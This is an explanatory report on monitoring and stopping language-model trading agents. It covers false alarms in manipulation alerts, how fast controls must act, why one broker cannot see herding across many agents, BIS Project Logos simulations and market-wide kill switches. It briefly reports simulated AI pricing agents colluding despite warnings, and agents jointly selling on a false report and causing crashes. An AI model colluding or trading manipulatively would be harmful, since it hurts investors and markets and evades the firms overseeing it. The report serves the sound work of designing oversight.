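More sensitive alerts can raise more false alarms. Nandi and colleagues tried three kinds of alert on five legitimate programs with fixed rules, in 100 sessions each. The first, based on written conduct rules, raised no false alarms. The second, which compared the number of orders and cancellations with the number of trades, flagged 22 sessions of a large market maker and one session among the other four programs. The third, trained on examples, flagged 15 sessions of the large market maker and none of the others.

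On average, the second alert was wrong in 4.6 per cent of legitimate sessions and the third in 3 per cent, but almost all of the false alarms fell on one trader, whose ordinary business involves placing and cancelling many orders. If each alert had automatically stopped trading, the market would have lost its largest market maker in about a fifth of sessions.

False alarms also far outnumber real ones when misconduct is rare. Suppose one in 1,000 of the large market maker's sessions involves manipulation, and the third alert always catches it. Staff would receive about 150 false alarms for each real case, and would probably learn to ignore the alert.

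The simulation is limited because its other traders follow simple formulas and don't learn. The market-making results for Sonnet come from only 120 sessions, and the false-alarm rates depend on how the researchers designed their one large market maker. But all 1,680 sessions cost only $18.60 in model fees, so a broker could run a similar experiment before it lets a new model trade, and again whenever the supplier announces an update.

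### How fast a control has to act

RTS 6 allows five seconds for an alert. At the average pace of Knight's unwanted trades, a program would take on about $12.5 million of new positions in that time. Someone may take much longer to respond, as happened at Citigroup.

An automatic stop avoids this wait, but it also acts on every false alarm. In the simulated market with hundreds of language-model traders, the most effective halt also interrupted trading when nothing was wrong. Firms can reduce this problem with two thresholds, a low one that alerts a person and a much higher one that stops the program. ESMA's soft and hard blocks work this way for single orders.

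A false stop may only annoy a small investor, but it can be costly for a fund whose agent is halfway through a hedge. RTS 6 therefore requires firms to plan how they will manage outstanding orders and positions after a shutdown, which a kill switch can't do by itself.

Language-model agents are slow by the standards of algorithmic trading, and some take minutes to reach a decision. This in principle gives a person time to intervene between decisions, but Robinhood alone has more than 150,000 accounts with agents, and Breeden thinks relying on a human in the loop for all of an agent's actions is unlikely to be realistic. Slow agents may be the easiest to stop automatically, since a check that takes a second or two would hardly delay them.

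### What one firm's monitoring cannot see

All of these controls belong to a single firm, which can see its own orders, its clients' orders and public prices, but does not know who else is trading or why.

Suppose 200 customers, spread evenly over 20 brokers, each have a language-model agent holding 300 shares priced at $100. All the agents read the same false report and sell. Each broker sees ten sales of $30,000, or $300,000 in total, which is unlikely to breach any sensible limit. In the simulated market, sales by 200 such agents usually caused a flash crash. Every broker could have complied fully with RTS 6 or Rule 15c3-5, and the only unusual thing in its records would be the falling price.

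ESMA recommends that firms measure the price impact of their own orders during the day and adjust their limits accordingly. This would help a firm that is moving the market by itself, but it would help less here because each broker's share of the selling is small and the fall would seem to come from elsewhere.

The Bank of England has started to treat this as a problem for regulators. Its staff are studying agentic trading, and in its July 2026 *Financial Stability Report* the Bank asks whether the financial system can observe and contain what many AI agents do together. It does not regard the danger as immediate. Trading firms still use more autonomous AI mostly for research, coding and other lower-risk work, but they might start to rely on it for trading decisions if it outperforms their older models in tests.

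In April, Breeden told Parliament's Treasury Committee that the Bank was working on simulations of herding by AI agents. The committee had accused the Bank of a "wait and see" approach and wanted AI-specific stress tests. The simulations are now part of *Project Logos* (2026), in which the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation owned by central banks, is working with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. BIS announced the project in June and listed it as ongoing.

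The BIS's Project Logos puts language-model agents in charge of portfolios in a simulated market. According to an outline, also titled *Project Logos*, the researchers want to find out what makes the agents act alike, whether they amplify stress, and which interventions change their behaviour. They will also compare these agents with ones that follow simple rules. That comparison would be especially useful because markets crashed long before language models existed, and a regulator needs to know whether the new agents are any worse than the programs they replace.

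Different kinds of AI may need different remedies. In an ECB simulation, Q-learning programs withdrew too much money from an investment fund. Staying invested sometimes left them with nothing, while withdrawing always paid a little, so according to the ECB, each default during training lowered the value they assigned to staying. Source confirmation, which worked well against false headlines, would not correct this. To choose a remedy, a supervisor would have to know what kind of AI firms were using and how they had trained it.

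Firms do not have to report their use of AI to supervisors in any standard form. ESMA notes that neither RTS 6 nor the law behind it specifically mentions AI, and recommends that supervisors look at how firms take account of AI in their yearly self-assessments. These assessments could give a regulator a rough list of which firms use which AI systems, although it might be up to a year out of date.

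### A kill switch for the whole market

In *Agents of change*, Breeden asked whether markets might need guardrails similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, which could limit or stop trading market-wide if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She left this question for the simulations to explore and did not propose a design.

Such a switch would address the problem of the 20 brokers, because it would not depend on any of them noticing that something was wrong. Deciding what it should stop is harder. Stopping all trading is simple, but it also halts traders who had nothing to do with the problem. Stopping only AI agents requires a way to recognise their orders. RTS 6 requires firms to keep track of which algorithm sent each order, but a regulator would also need to know, within seconds, which of those algorithms relied on a language model. Even then, the switch would not stop orders that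 people placed on a model's advice.

Someone would also have to decide when to use the switch. A rule based on prices is fast, but prices sometimes fall sharply for good reasons, and traders who expect a stop may hurry to sell before it comes. A committee could consider the reasons but might act too late, since the 2010 crash was over in about 20 minutes. If only one country had a switch, agents might go on selling related assets elsewhere.

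Breeden also suggested exploring whether agents' objectives could take account of public policy. This would avoid the drawbacks of a stop and might only require adding an instruction to each prompt. The evidence so far gives little reason to rely on this approach. A reminder about conduct helped Sonnet but not Haiku, and a warning to pricing agents reduced collusion but did not end it.

A market-wide stop could also remove traders that are helping, such as the Gemini agents that bought falling shares in the simulated market.
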